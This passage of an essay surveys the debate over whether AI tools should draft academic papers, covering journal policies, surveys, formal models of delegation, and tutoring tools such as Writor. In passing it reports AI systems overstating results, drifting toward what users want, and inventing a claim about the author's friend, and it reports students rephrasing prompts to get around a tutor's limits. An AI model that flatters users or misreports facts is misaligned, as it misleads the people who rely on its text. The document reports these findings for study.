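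Basbøll then argues that the researcher needs correcting as well as the paper. A journal can attach a correction to the paper, but the researcher will run the next study, teach students and speak to journalists. If she calibrates her instruments badly, she has to change what she does. So he rejects the view of Daniel Kodsi, the magazine editor he is answering, that the research matters and the researcher doesn't.

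The last step in the argument is that writing helps scholars correct their beliefs. An academic paragraph makes a claim and then supports, elaborates or defends it, so a scholar who composes one makes the logical connections between her beliefs explicit. Basbøll borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a "web of belief", in which finer threads let her change one more precisely when counter-evidence arrives, without discarding the whole theory. He concludes that the words should come from the person whose beliefs are to be corrected, even when every claim a machine would have made is true.

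Suppose a reviewer of the nap study objects that any grogginess would have worn off long before the nurses filled in their questionnaires. If the researcher thought of the grogginess explanation herself, she probably knows what else depends on it, perhaps the timing of her next experiment. If an AI tool supplied it in the draft, she may simply delete the sentence, which improves the paper but not her understanding of naps.

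A supporter of machine drafting could accept most of this. If a researcher checks a machine-drafted explanation, comes to believe it and signs the paper, critics can correct her belief. Similarly, one or two members of a collaboration often write most of the text, and readers still expect the others to learn from its mistakes. Basbøll answers that researchers involved in replication scandals have blamed errors on their assistants and co-authors, and that shared work is acceptable only if readers can presume that the people who sign a text meant it. But a responsible author can mean a text she did not draft. Basbøll's argument rules out machine drafting only if composing a text prepares an author for correction better than carefully checking it does. This is the "writing is thinking" argument again, with the same gap in the evidence, and Basbøll acknowledges that he could be wrong.

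Correction of a researcher's reasoning often begins with a supervisor, well before publication. A scientist with decades of experience complains in *In which generative AI interferes with scientific training* (2026) of having to work twice as hard to find the sloppy logic and missing pieces in polished AI prose. The early-career researcher misses out on the back-and-forth that an imperfect draft would have started. Even if composing did nothing for the trainee's thinking, her clumsy paragraph would still show the supervisor where she is confused.

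This is one person's experience, and a supervisor can also find confusion by asking questions. If that experience is typical, it counts against polishing with AI as much as against drafting with it, because a trainee who has a tool smooth out a muddled paragraph also hides the confusion. The obvious remedy is for trainees to give their supervisor the rough draft before using any tool on it, whatever the journal later allows.

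### A record of how people understand their subject

In *Why Scientific Papers Should Still Be Written by Humans*, Thomas Spielauer (2026) argues that the way a paper is written is evidence of how people understood its subject, which a historian can use only if the authors chose the words. Authors choose which observation to stress, which analogy to use, and whether to call a result "surprising" or merely "not inconsistent with" a theory. An odd term can reveal which research group influenced them. Spielauer admits that he reads papers for the facts and doesn't much care who wrote them. He also regards hallucination as an increasingly weak reason for restrictions, because a well-built system can retrieve the cited papers, compare them with the text and correct itself.

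Spielauer describes the effect of AI rewriting with a formula:

P_published(y) = ∫ P_AI(y | x) · P_human(x) dx

When a model rewrites scholarly texts, the mix that readers see depends on what human authors would have written and how the model changes it. Models tend to replace unusual wording with conventional wording, so the published texts are less varied than the human ones, even if each keeps its meaning.

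Papers also serve as training material for later models, which creates a loop:

P_next = (1 − α) · P_human + α · P_model

P_next is the mix of writing that the next model learns from, and α is the share of it that earlier models have influenced. Under the formula, variety shrinks only if each model favours common phrasing over rare phrasing. If each model instead reproduced its training texts faithfully, the fresh human share, 1 − α, would pull the mix back towards human writing in every round. Spielauer thinks models do favour common phrasing, and the effect grows with α. Better tools would therefore make the problem worse, because researchers would use them more and so raise α.

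O'Sullivan makes a simpler version of the argument, about the individual reader. Readers take a transition between two paragraphs as a sign that somebody made an inference, and a well-chosen example as a sign that somebody considered others. They credit the author with that thinking and assume that she also noticed the obvious objection. They give machine-drafted prose the same credit, though no such deliberation went into it. Disclosure would deal with much of this, since a reader who knows that a tool wrote the passage can withhold the credit.

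Spielauer wants the human wording itself, so disclosure would not satisfy him. He would let AI search, calculate, check citations and attack the argument. He would even let it criticize the prose, for instance by pointing out that "it" could mean the detector or the sample, but he would not let it supply a better paragraph. This is stricter than an ordinary support-only rule, because it excludes rewriting and, by the same reasoning, machine translation. On his account, correcting spelling does little damage.

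Human-written papers have never purely reflected an author's thinking, because co-authors, reviewers, copy-editors and journal templates also shape the text. These influences don't all push in the same direction, though, as a few widely used models might. A bigger difficulty is that reserving drafting for humans would burden authors, while much of the benefit would go to historians and the builders of future models. Archives could preserve some of the same evidence more easily by collecting notes and early drafts.

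Spielauer's hope of keeping the scientific literature as an uncontaminated sample also comes late. Saad and Ting estimate that most recent astronomy papers already had help from a language model. Much of that help was probably language editing, which is just what he wants to keep out. In such a field, a rule could at best start a new human-written record or label what remains of the old one.

### A line that people can follow

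Requarth used to give scientists the standard advice to use AI responsibly, by handing over the needless struggle and keeping the useful part. He no longer believes they can tell the two apart. His example is the aims page of a grant application, which sets out what the project is supposed to achieve. A writer who is stuck on it may be tired, may be missing the right words, or may not know what she is trying to say. The struggle is useful only in the last case, but all three feel the same. She finds out which it was afterwards, when it is too late to decide whether to use the tool.

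People misjudge their own learning in other settings too. In one experiment Requarth cites, participants learned to identify painters' styles much better when they studied the painters in mixed order, yet 78% thought studying one painter at a time had worked as well or better. He doubts that scientific expertise helps people avoid this mistake. After 15 years of professional writing, he still accepts a serviceable machine-written paragraph and realizes later that he never worked out what he thought.

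If researchers can't make this judgement case by case, a rule that spares them from making it has an advantage. A doctoral student can tell on her first day whether the tool produced the first wording. Requarth's graduate programme voted to prohibit AI for thesis proposals and dissertations, knowing that it could hardly enforce the ban. The faculty wanted to signal that it values this work and that students should do it themselves at least once. Requarth calls the decision a bet. He would protect first papers, first grants and qualifying exams in particular, which falls well short of forbidding established scientists to draft with AI.

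The line between drafting and other uses of AI is less clear in practice. The Modern Humanities Research Association's *AI Policy for Authors and Peer Reviewers* separates "assistive" from "generative" use and relies on worked scenarios to explain the difference. A scholar writing about a mainly English text may use a tool to get a rough translation of its short Latin tags, but not to translate large portions of texts that have major significance for her research. "Large" and "major" are matters of degree, so she still has to use her judgement. Drafting from a researcher's notes raises the same problem, since some notes are nearly finished prose. Even so, she can judge how much of the wording is hers more reliably than whether an hour of frustration is doing her any good.

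A total ban is the clearest rule, because nobody has to ask whether a use was assistive. But it also forbids grammar checks, which most of the arguments for human drafting give little reason to forbid. A support-only rule has smaller problems of the same kind. It stops a tool from drafting a list of laboratory equipment, yet it permits the grant boilerplate that, as O'Sullivan concedes, people write on autopilot and could hardly defend.

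### What astronomers told their journal

In 2025, the journal Astronomy & Astrophysics (A&A) emailed 13 questions about the future of publishing, including AI, to 28,787 people who had written or co-written its papers in the previous three years. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,944 people from 69 countries, about 10% of those contacted, replied between 20 May and 16 June. Doctoral students and postdocs made up 42% of respondents, and mid-career and senior scientists 55%. Respondents rated options under each question from 1 to 5 and could add comments.

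Survey respondents strongly supported letting authors use AI for language editing and writing assistance, and considered it acceptable if it did not alter the scientific content. Few supported using it to generate scientific content or using it without restrictions. A vocal minority wanted tighter limits or outright bans on AI-generated text, and warned of hidden errors, fabricated references and overly uniform prose. Some respondents also feared that researchers would lose writing and critical-thinking skills.

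This seems to favor the support-only position, but the wording is ambiguous. "Writing assistance" could include a first draft made from the author's notes. In the comments, most respondents rejected generated scientific content "without human validation", but an author who carefully checks her draft would provide that validation. Many also thought that education and clear policies would work better than prohibitions that are hard to enforce. Nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so the survey may overrepresent people with firm opinions. Its answers are also a year and a half old.

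A Nature poll of 5,000 researchers that May also found sharp divisions over which uses of AI are appropriate, although respondents generally accepted using chatbots to help prepare manuscripts (Library Learning Space, 2025).

The journal did not respond to its survey by banning AI drafting. Under the statement A&A (2026) published in June, authors may use AI to improve language, write code and search for information without disclosing it. They must disclose any other use of generative AI, so an astronomer may submit a discussion section that a tool drafted if she names the tool and says what it did.

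## The case for letting tools draft under a responsible author

Several journals already accept AI-drafted text if the authors disclose it and take responsibility for the text. Defenders of this policy think it matters little who first worded a sentence, once a competent person has checked it and signed the paper. Some of their arguments support less AI drafting than these defenders think.

### Writers have always had help

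Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, regards an AI draft as one more kind of help for writers, who have always relied on teachers, editors, friends, dictionaries, style guides and everything they have read. Basbøll quotes his side of their exchange in *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*. Kodsi argues that writing exists to communicate, so we should first ask whether a text says something true, useful or illuminating, and who produced a given sentence matters much less. He grants that a narrow range of writing is self-expression, but he excludes academic writing because its purpose is to circulate claims and arguments. Research assistants, editors and reviewers already shape papers extensively, and nobody thinks their help invalidates the work.

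In July the magazine ran a longer version of the argument, *Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), with ChatGPT 5.4 as its named author. The essay rejects the idea that a writer's struggle makes a text more valuable, since nobody thinks a calculation is better for having been done longhand. Words have meaning, it argues, because they belong to a public language in which others can test and answer them, whichever mind they came from. On this view, AI increases the scale and speed of assistance but introduces nothing new in principle.

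The byline makes the essay a test of its own thesis. Its denial that writing exists mainly to show "the unaided workings of an individual mind" repeats, almost word for word, a sentence that Basbøll quoted from Kodsi in April. A reader can't tell how much of the rest Kodsi believes. This doesn't matter if readers only need to judge the argument on its merits, but anyone with an objection would have to take it up with a person, because the model was due to be withdrawn two weeks after publication, according to the author's note.

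The essay also mostly addresses a Romantic picture of authorship that defenders of human drafting in scholarship don't need. They say that composing a discussion section helps a researcher understand her results and prepares her to be corrected, and a person can believe this without finding anything noble in struggling over sentences.

More seriously, most earlier aids did not choose the claims. A dictionary can offer the nap researcher synonyms for a word she already wants to use, but it could not have supplied the claim that the nurses were still groggy from waking. The comparison with arithmetic fails for a similar reason. Longhand and a calculator should give the same answer because the numbers determine it, but her table of results is compatible with many different discussion sections.

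Kodsi's human examples are more convincing. A supervisor may write an interpretation into a trainee's draft, and a postdoc may write the whole discussion for senior colleagues to sign, so some earlier helpers did choose claims. But a person who supplies the central interpretation normally becomes a co-author and can explain it when a critic asks. An LLM can do neither under current rules. If the nap researcher keeps the grogginess explanation, she has to be able to defend it on her own.

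The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that readers lose something as well. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have limited time and often can't judge every detail, so they rely on evidence about whether a text deserves their trust. An expert's choice of words is such evidence because it reflects sensitivities she may not know she has. Her approval of a draft is weaker evidence, since when reading she easily lets pass an approximate word that she would not have chosen herself.

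Dale Miller replied in the comments that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter disagreed, because published papers vary a great deal and the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than any reviewer. Both can be right, since peer review supplies some of the missing evidence, but probably less of it where readers depend on the author's judgement.

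### Thinking without writing

The title of Kyle Munkittrick's essay "Writing Is Not Thinking" contradicts "writing is thinking," the slogan behind much of the case for human drafting. If the slogan means that writing and thinking are the same activity, it is false, because people reason about experiments while running them and fill in forms without reasoning about anything.

None of these counterexamples refutes the weaker claim that writing contributes to thinking. Exercise isn't the same as health, and some people are healthy without it, but it doesn't follow that giving it up is harmless. Refuting the weaker claim would require showing that researchers who check a draft end up understanding their results as well as researchers who write one. That question has to be settled by experiments rather than by arguments about what writing is.

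If writing and thinking are not the same thing, we can't conclude that nobody thought about a paper just because a tool wrote its first draft. The nap researcher may have spent a month arguing with colleagues about the sleepiness scores before she opened the tool. How much the draft adds to or takes from her understanding depends on how much she had settled beforehand.

### Handing over the routine passages

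The division-of-labour argument is based on the researcher's limited time. Suppose the nap researcher needs six hours to write her methods section, but only one to brief a tool and two to check the result. Delegating the section gives her three hours to test whether her sleepiness questionnaire is valid. Delegating a whole paper could save more time. Requarth (2026), in *The next unit of science*, describes PaperOrchestra, a Google system in which five specialized agents turn a researcher's raw lab notes into a submission-ready manuscript, with figures and verified citations, in about 40 minutes.

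The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2025), in *Techniques for supercharging academic writing with generative AI*, gives the fullest account of how researchers might divide the work with AI. He expects it to allow cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool to free attention for other things. He also expects it to stimulate thinking, since an LLM can offer counterarguments or a framing that the author hadn't considered. It can help while the author works out the message and outline, and later while she drafts and revises. Lin sorts the help into five levels, some of which are support and others drafting.

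| Lin's level | What the LLM does | Support or drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Basic editing | Corrects spelling and grammar, suggests synonyms | Support |
| Structural editing | Reshapes a text for clarity and coherence | Support, unless the new order changes the emphasis |
| Derivative content | Writes abstracts, summaries and titles from existing text | Drafting, though from the author's own material |
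| New content | Continues a passage, adds ideas or perspectives | Drafting |
| Evaluation | Points out strengths and weaknesses | Support |

At each level, the LLM can act as a coach, which only makes suggestions, or as a co-writer, which supplies text for the manuscript. Lin thinks coaching is better for learning to write and co-writing is better for finishing a particular project. That is a considerable concession for doctoral students, since learning is much of the reason they write papers.

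Lin used LLMs more cautiously than the framework requires. He already had a clear concept and story for the article, so he outlined it without an LLM. He used ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2 extensively for editing and had them continue the text only occasionally, when he was stuck. For the part on ethics, he listed the points himself before asking ChatGPT about their order. Most of this would satisfy a support-only rule, but the continuations would not.

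One objection is that passages may be less routine than they look. In *Just start writing*, the life scientist Blekhman says that writing even the methods section forces a researcher to test her ideas, and he recommends writing the study design before running the experiment. Grant proposals he expected to be easy to write have turned out not to work once he tried to put them on paper. Requarth similarly objects that PaperOrchestra removes the weeks in which a scientist might notice that one result doesn't follow from another as neatly as expected.

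The argument for delegating drafting to a tool is strong for passages whose content is fixed before anyone words it, such as a list of equipment, a data-availability statement or a standard statistical procedure. The researcher can check each item against a record. The argument weakens as more of the content remains open, and it is weakest for the discussion section. Yet researchers seem to use LLMs more in discussion sections. Holzwarth and colleagues found traces of LLMs there about twice as often as in methods sections of the same length, although much of that may be language editing.

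Researchers also may not spend the time they save on research. Requarth cites a December 2025 study in Science, which found that researchers who use LLMs publish significantly more papers than they did before. They may be doing more science, or dividing the same amount into more papers.

### An abstract and a blog

An abstract drafted by a tool can have faults that are easy to miss, even though abstracts seem among the safest things to delegate because the paper already contains everything they need to say. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Mills (2026), an editor, describes giving Claude an academic paper and its reviewers' comments and asking for a new abstract. The result looked good, but Mills rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude's version had included unnecessary material and stressed unimportant points. Claude later made two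 small criticisms of Mills's version, and Mills accepted one.

This was one abstract, and Mills already disliked AI prose, but it shows how a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still contain choices that a skimming reader misses. One commenter on the post lets Claude write most of a research paper, reasoning that the words only convey results. Another replied that this might work for an "I ran this experiment and found that" paper, but that Claude overstates results so often that writing the paper oneself can be easier.

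Mills argues that human writing is evidence of human thinking. Someone who writes about an idea she doesn't understand produces a mess until she sorts the idea out. An LLM turns the same muddle into clear paragraphs with citations and caveats, so readers can no longer tell whether the writer understood the idea.

Stafiniak (2026) replied that same spring with *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, co-written with Claude. Stafiniak writes a philosophy blog around a full-time job, bringing ideas from years of reading to conversations with Claude that last several hours and yield roughly one article a day. Without the tool, those ideas would have stayed in notebooks. Stafiniak argues that people in this position would otherwise leave their ideas unwritten. The essay also argues that good prose has always been a poor guide to good thinking, as referees for philosophy journals know, so readers should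 judge the ideas directly by asking whether they are consistent, explain the phenomena and engage with the literature.

The essay adds that deep expertise can make writing harder, because experts see too many connections to put them in order, and an LLM is good at finding an order. It concludes that thinking and writing sentences are separable, and that they seemed inseparable only when people had no other way to get the sentences written.

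Stafiniak and Claude are frank about the risks. They think Mills has underestimated the problem, because current models can go beyond polishing a vague idea and build a coherent case for a thesis, with arguments and sources, that drifts towards what the user wants to be true. They also admit that some of the blog's arguments and examples came from Claude and stayed because they were interesting, even where they weren't exactly what Stafiniak would have said. They call this closer to curation than to traditional authorship.

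A blog that presents its positions as conjectures can work this way, but a journal article usually can't. PLOS, for example, requires interpretations and conclusions to be the authors' own ideas. "Interesting enough to leave in" is also a low standard for a claim about why nurses feel tired. And the choice between AI-written text and no text applies more to a hobby than to a job. Without a drafting tool, salaried researchers would mostly publish later or less, though those who write in a second language may face something closer to Stafiniak's choice.

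The essay's postscript begins by saying that a friend had raised an objection after reading a draft. Stafiniak added a correction in brackets, explaining that the friend had never seen the article and that Claude had jumped to conclusions. The human check worked here, but a false statement about one's own friend is about the easiest error for a writer to catch. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even detailed notes and careful editing don't make an AI draft safe, because it goes wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

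### Papers that machines read

A newer argument is that prose matters less because software increasingly reads papers for people. The computational biologist Lior Pachter and his colleagues built OpenEval, which splits papers into claims and the evidence for them. Requarth reports that OpenEval extracted nearly 2 million claims from about 16,000 papers in the journal eLife. It assessed 93% of the claims in a given manuscript, compared with 68% for human reviewers, and agreed with the reviewers 81% of the time. Pachter's group wants to publish results in machine-readable form and treat the narrative as a layer of interpretation.

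Others would go further. Downes (2026), in *Reimagining research papers as interactive and reliable AI agents*, summarizes a September Nature paper on Paper2Agent, which converts a paper, along with its data and code, into an agent that other AI systems can use. Its developers expect journals to add an "agent availability" section. Hahnel, in *Do we actually need to write research papers at all*, favours publishing reports as findings come in and letting machines decide what is significant for each reader.

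Despite its title, the mid-2026 Nature editorial *The future of science communication is not an article like this* does not support this argument. It is about reaching the public through short videos, and announces that Nature has joined TikTok. It does not discuss machines reading research papers.

If software does most of the reading, as the argument assumes, it needs the nap study's sample, measures, effect sizes and data, not a fluent discussion section, whoever drafts it. That is a better reason to publish less prose, or to generate it when a reader asks, than to have a tool draft the usual amount. If some narrative remains because people want to know what the researcher makes of her results, her own judgement matters most there.

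Mathematicians can already check a proof separately from the paper that explains it. After Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao proved a key case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in 2023, contributors translated the proof into the checking language Lean within three weeks and caught a minor error that people had missed. The Lean version guarantees the steps, and the paper explains why they matter and what intuitions guided them. Requarth points out that empirical studies have no equivalent guarantee.

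Some people who work on machine-readable science want humans to keep writing the papers. Parkinson leads a project that uses LLMs to extract findings about pesticides and bees, and reports in *Writing science that humans and machines can read* (2026) that the models often confuse what a paper studied with what it only mentioned. In papers with several experiments, they also often pair methods with the wrong findings. If the nap paper includes speculation about grogginess, such a system might record it as a study of grogginess. Parkinson proposes that each paper carry a structured summary, which an LLM drafts and the authors correct. This is a good use of machine drafting, since the finished paper determines what the summary should contain. Parkinson would keep the paper itself for people to interpret and debate.

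### What the responsible author takes on

Defenders of machine drafting in research generally accept that somebody has to verify the text and answer for it. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, says that scientists who use agents able to do research independently have a duty to oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what the agents contributed, and respond to questions and concerns about the work. Lin likewise asks authors to check facts and sources and to record and report the help they received, and warns that relying too heavily on LLMs could erode their writing skills.

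A Springer Nature community post, *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* (2026), argues that a signature is not enough. Like Trattner, it recommends that researchers record their choices as they work, and it says the record should include the alternatives they rejected and the points where they overruled the AI.

The astronomer Hogg (2026), in *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, objects that agents make human interpretation of results unnecessary and will cause substantial distrust in the literature. A researcher who fulfils all of Pennock's duties still interprets her results, only later in the process. But to judge the grogginess explanation properly, she has to think of rival explanations, look up how long grogginess lasts after a short nap, and decide how strongly to word the claim. By then she has done most of the work of writing the paragraph, and the tool has saved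 her little. She can save a lot of time by checking less, and readers could not tell that she had from a statement that she takes full responsibility.

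## Proposals to limit drafting by order, task or type of text

A tool could save the nap researcher a good deal of time on the description of her reaction-time test, but it saves her little on a discussion section that she has to think through anyway. It also matters whether she interprets her results before or after she reads the tool's draft. People who take the middle position therefore want limits that depend on when a tool drafts and what it drafts.

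Johan Fourie makes the most detailed case for such limits in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a 2026 working paper that shares its title with Munkittrick's essay. Fourie's opening example is a historian with two explanations for her findings in an archive. One is familiar from the literature. The other is new and accounts for a document that the familiar one can't explain. If she asks a model for a draft before writing anything, she will probably get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change it, but she is now comparing revisions with a finished text instead of building an account from the archive.

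### Seven tasks and three outcomes

Fourie thinks much of the disagreement comes from treating writing as one activity. Writing involves at least seven tasks, and the case for delegating is stronger for some than for others.

| Task | In the nap study | Fourie's starting view on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Inscription and transcription | Turning "reaction time better" into a correct sentence | Often fine |
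| Externalisation (making a vague idea explicit) | Spelling out "maybe people judge own fatigue badly" | Risky, since learning and discovery happen here |
| Generating candidates | Listing rival explanations for the sleepiness scores | Useful only if the author has criteria for comparing them |
| Revision and criticism | Noticing that a paragraph leaves those scores unexplained | A plausible place for people and AI to work together |
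| Selection and verification | Deciding whether the evidence supports the grogginess explanation | The author remains accountable |
| Narrative design | Choosing whether to open with reaction times or medication errors | Part of the author's judgement, because it changes what readers believe |
| Deliberate practice | Getting better at all of this before the next study | Today's manuscript can't show its value |

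Delegating these tasks can affect the manuscript, what its author can later do without the tool, and the field. Fourie uses "the field" to mean how many distinct explanations researchers keep under study and how hard it is to find reliable work. A doctoral student could hand in a better discussion section but become worse at judging the next one, and readers would not know because they see only the manuscript.

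### Five versions or twenty

For the manuscript, Fourie treats working out an argument as a search. The author produces a version, checks it against her evidence and keeps the best one so far. The number of versions she can examine is

n = B / (c_v + c_s)

where B is the time she has, c_v is the time it takes to produce a version and c_s is the time it takes to check one. Give her 40 hours. If a version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can test 40/8 = 5 of them. If a tool cuts the writing to one hour, she can test 40/2 = 20. Even if drafts cost her no time at all, she can test at most 40/1 = 40, and she would spend all her time checking.

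More versions help, but each additional one helps less. If their quality varied evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 5 would score 83 on average, the best of 20 would score 95 and the best of 40 would score 98. These gains depend on the versions really differing and on the author recognizing the best one. Drafts from a single model tend to resemble one another, as Fourie notes, so 20 of them may help no more than a much smaller number of more varied drafts.

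McCloskey's scrambled egg is a more serious objection to the formula. In the formula, faster drafting does not change how long checking takes or how well it is done. But if the author used to discover what was wrong with her argument during those seven hours of writing, a version she did not write would take longer to check. If checking took five hours instead of one, she could finish only six machine-drafted versions in her 40 hours, one more than the five she could have written herself. Fourie admits to having no full answer to McCloskey and limits the formula to tasks where composing and judging have little to do with each other.

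### What the author can do next year

For the author's own abilities, Fourie borrows the economic idea of human capital, a stock of skill that practice builds up and disuse wears down:

J_next = (1 − δ) · J_now + L(g, r, v, f; J_now)

J is the author's judgement, and δ is the share of it that fades over time. L is the judgement she gains from putting vague ideas into words herself (g), revising (r), verifying claims against sources and data (v), and getting feedback (f). L also depends on how good her judgement already is.

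Fourie then distinguishes two tasks she might delegate to a tool. If the tool puts the problem into words for the first time, g falls, but g may not fall at all if the tool only writes sentences for an account she has already worked out. Much of the middle position depends on this distinction. O'Sullivan would presumably reject it, because in O'Sullivan's view choosing among sentences is how an author finds out which claim she can defend.

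Whether delegation is worthwhile also depends on how much anyone cares about the author's later judgement:

W = Q + ω · J_next

Let ω be the weight given to the author's later judgement relative to the quality of the manuscript. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having a tool draft the discussion section improves the manuscript by 5 points and lowers the author's later judgement by 2. Using the tool is then worthwhile only if ω is below 2.5. An editor with one submission to assess may put ω near zero, but a university training students should not. On this reasoning, a journal could sensibly allow drafting that a graduate school forbids.

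The model predicts that if a tool replaces an author's own practice, her output with the tool rises but her performance on new problems without it falls. Under further assumptions, including that weaker authors delegate more, it also predicts that the gap between authors narrows in assisted work and widens in unaided work. A tool that criticizes her own attempts could instead improve her judgement, because she would revise more and get more feedback.

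### The author's own account first

Fourie also worries that authors who read a generated draft first may favour later versions that resemble it, especially if they are unsure of their argument. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to judge alternatives against the first one seen. Testing more versions won't remove the bias, because it affects how authors rank all of them.

With a generated draft, an author who stops working also has a plausible paper instead of a blank page. Suppose another attempt would take 8 units of effort today and improve the paper by 10 units later. A patient author would make the attempt, but one who values later benefits at 70% of immediate ones would count the improvement as only 7 units and keep the draft.

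Fourie therefore recommends that the author write her own account before she asks the tool for finished prose. The account can be rough, but it should set down her research question, main claim, evidence, causal structure and remaining uncertainties in a form she can check later. This gives her a standard that doesn't depend on the tool's draft. Before polishing any one explanation, she can ask the tool for several incompatible ones and for the evidence that would distinguish them. She checks claims against sources and data herself, and the tool can criticize her account and help with the language.

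This human-first order is looser than a support-only rule because the author's account can be rough, so a tool may still write the paper's first full draft.

Fourie acknowledges that little of this has been tested. No study of scholars has examined whether a generated draft pulls authors towards its framing or makes them stop too early. Nor has anyone directly tested the prediction that shared tools will narrow the questions a field studies. The direct evidence that assisted work can improve while unaided performance falls comes from school students doing mathematics. Preprint data fit the prediction that second-language writers gain most from easier drafting, but the data measure the number of papers, not the quality of their arguments. Experiments on hiring and investment more directly support the prediction that fluent prose becomes a less reliable sign of quality.

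The recommended order is also a conjecture. Fourie cites an experiment in which advisers explained data in ways that favoured their own conclusions. Having people reason privately first reduced the advisers' influence only slightly, and the reduction could have been due to chance. True beginners may also learn more from a worked example than from an unaided attempt. If tests show that writing one's own account first offers no protection, Fourie wants institutions to drop the requirement.

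Fourie reports in a footnote to the paper that Claude models and OpenAI's Codex helped with mapping the literature, deriving the mathematics, drafting and revising, and that Fourie checked the cited claims and formal results, but does not say whether Fourie wrote an account before using them. This omission doesn't make the argument wrong, but it shows how little a disclosure can reveal about the order of work. Fourie calls the statement "a promise, not a proof".

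Two studies of other kinds of writing are relevant to whether the person or the AI should write first, though both measured how people felt about their text, not how well they understood it. *PeerPen* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who write mental-health support messages to one another. One participant felt most secure about owning a message after writing it first and then strengthening it with the tool. Another, who had started with the tool, would have preferred to write first. *PeerPen* suggests from this that the order matters more than how much of the text comes from the AI, but a few comments are weak evidence for that claim.

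*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 176 people wrote an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with an editor that suggested sentences on request. Their sense of ownership was about 0.85 to 1 point lower on a seven-point scale for the assisted texts, and giving the tool a coaching persona did not prevent the drop. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since people may feel less attached to a cover letter than to an email. Still, the experiment suggests that even small suggestions, made on request, can make a text feel less like the writer's own.

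### Tools that leave the writing to the author

The "conversational companion" that Nussbaum and Bekerman presented in the journal *Thinking Skills and Creativity* in 2026 has humans write first. As Simon Rudkin describes it in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, the AI then checks the finished draft for coherence, alignment and "reconstructability", which presumably means whether a reader could retrace the reasoning. Authors can delegate these checks, but they must decide for themselves what the evidence means and what to conclude.

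In the nap study, such a tool could point out that the researcher never explains the unchanged sleepiness scores. It should not suggest grogginess as the explanation, because that would interpret her results for her. In *Yes, GenAI can make academic writing easier without making us less scholarly* (2026), Nicole Brownlie recommends similar habits with ordinary chatbots. Brownlie advises scholars to start from their own material, ask the tool to criticize rather than write, and treat its output as a diagnosis of their draft.

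*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* describes Writor, a prototype for student writers whose instructions forbid it to produce any text that a writer could copy. Before designing it, its developers interviewed writing tutors, one of whom never gives a student more than four consecutive words. Writor asks questions, reacts as a reader might and praises specific passages. If the writer wants an example, it looks for one elsewhere in her draft. If it finds none, it makes one up on another subject, such as how to introduce a paper about apples.

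The nap researcher could ask Writor why a paragraph is unconvincing, but the tool should not write her two missing sentences, reword the paragraph or translate it from Portuguese. These limits are stricter than a support-only rule. They also rule out the language help that Fourie is most willing to delegate, so a researcher following Fourie's advice would need a second tool.

Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor. Of the 25 who answered the question, 21 said it never gave them text they could copy. The developers checked the conversations of the other four and found copyable text in 5 of 94 turns. The reviewers generally preferred Writor to ordinary chatbots, especially if they disliked AI, but rated its overall helpfulness 3 out of 5. The study did not test Writor on student writers. The developers also acknowledge that a tool can steer a writer without supplying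 text, through what it praises, criticizes or ignores.

Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers who want a draft would switch to another tool, but students often resist tools that hold back answers. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between university students in scientific and technical courses and AI tools. Students mainly sought answers in 92% of conversations with an unrestricted assistant and in 66.5% of those with tools meant to guide them. When a tool offered guidance, they ignored it in 49% of cases, rephrased their question to get around it in 20.8% and asked outright for the answer in 18.3%. Students resisted the strictest tutor about twice as much as a more flexible one used earlier in the same course.

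The restrained tools may have reduced answer-seeking, but the courses also differed, which may explain part of the gap. The conversations also can't show how many students kept an ordinary chatbot open in another window. Kobler and colleagues say it is still untested whether the same patterns occur with writing tools.

Instructing a general model to limit its help may not work reliably. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that the learning modes offered by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave away answers in manual tests, though newer models have since replaced those tested.

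Researchers have more freedom than students to choose a tool that suits their aims. A researcher who wants to write her own discussion section may find it useful to have a tool that won't draft it, at least until a deadline is close. One who wants the draft will just find the tool inconvenient. Such tools can help people follow a support-only rule, but they can't replace it.

### Fixing the claims before the wording

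The companion restricts when authors may use AI and what they may use it for. Rudkin's own framework, released in October 2026, restricts what any revision may change, whether an AI, a co-author or a reviewer proposes it. Before revising, the author writes a "claim-preservation contract" that lists the claims her evidence does and does not support, the qualifications that must stay and the terms that nobody may replace.

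Rudkin also ranks the demands on a revision. Verified evidence and statistical correctness come first, then the contract, then the requirements of the journal and its reviewers, and finally style. Suppose an editor changes an observational study's finding that exposure to a programme "was associated with" lower non-participation to say that exposure "reduced" it. The author would reject the change, however well it reads, because it turns a correlation into a causal claim. Adding "may" would not fix this, because the study's design still doesn't provide evidence of causation. The author would also keep the next sentence, which explains that exposure was not random, even if cutting it would save space, because the contract lists that qualification as required.

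For the nap study, the contract would allow the claim that nurses who napped reacted faster but prohibit the claim that naps reduced medication errors. It would require a statement that errors were rare in both groups and reserve "sleepiness" for the questionnaire score. A tool that alternated "sleepiness" with "fatigue" for variety would blur a distinction her explanation depends on, since she suspects that nurses can be less tired without feeling less sleepy.

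Rudkin doesn't require a human-first draft, but an author can't write the contract without deciding what she claims. This provides part of what Fourie wants from the author's own account. The framework protects emphasis less well because it treats paragraph order as presentation. A draft that opens with medication errors and correctly qualifies its claims about them could satisfy the contract and still give readers the wrong idea of what matters. Rudkin, who used ChatGPT to help prepare and revise the paper, says there is no evidence yet that the framework improves manuscripts.

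### Methods, interpretations and opinions

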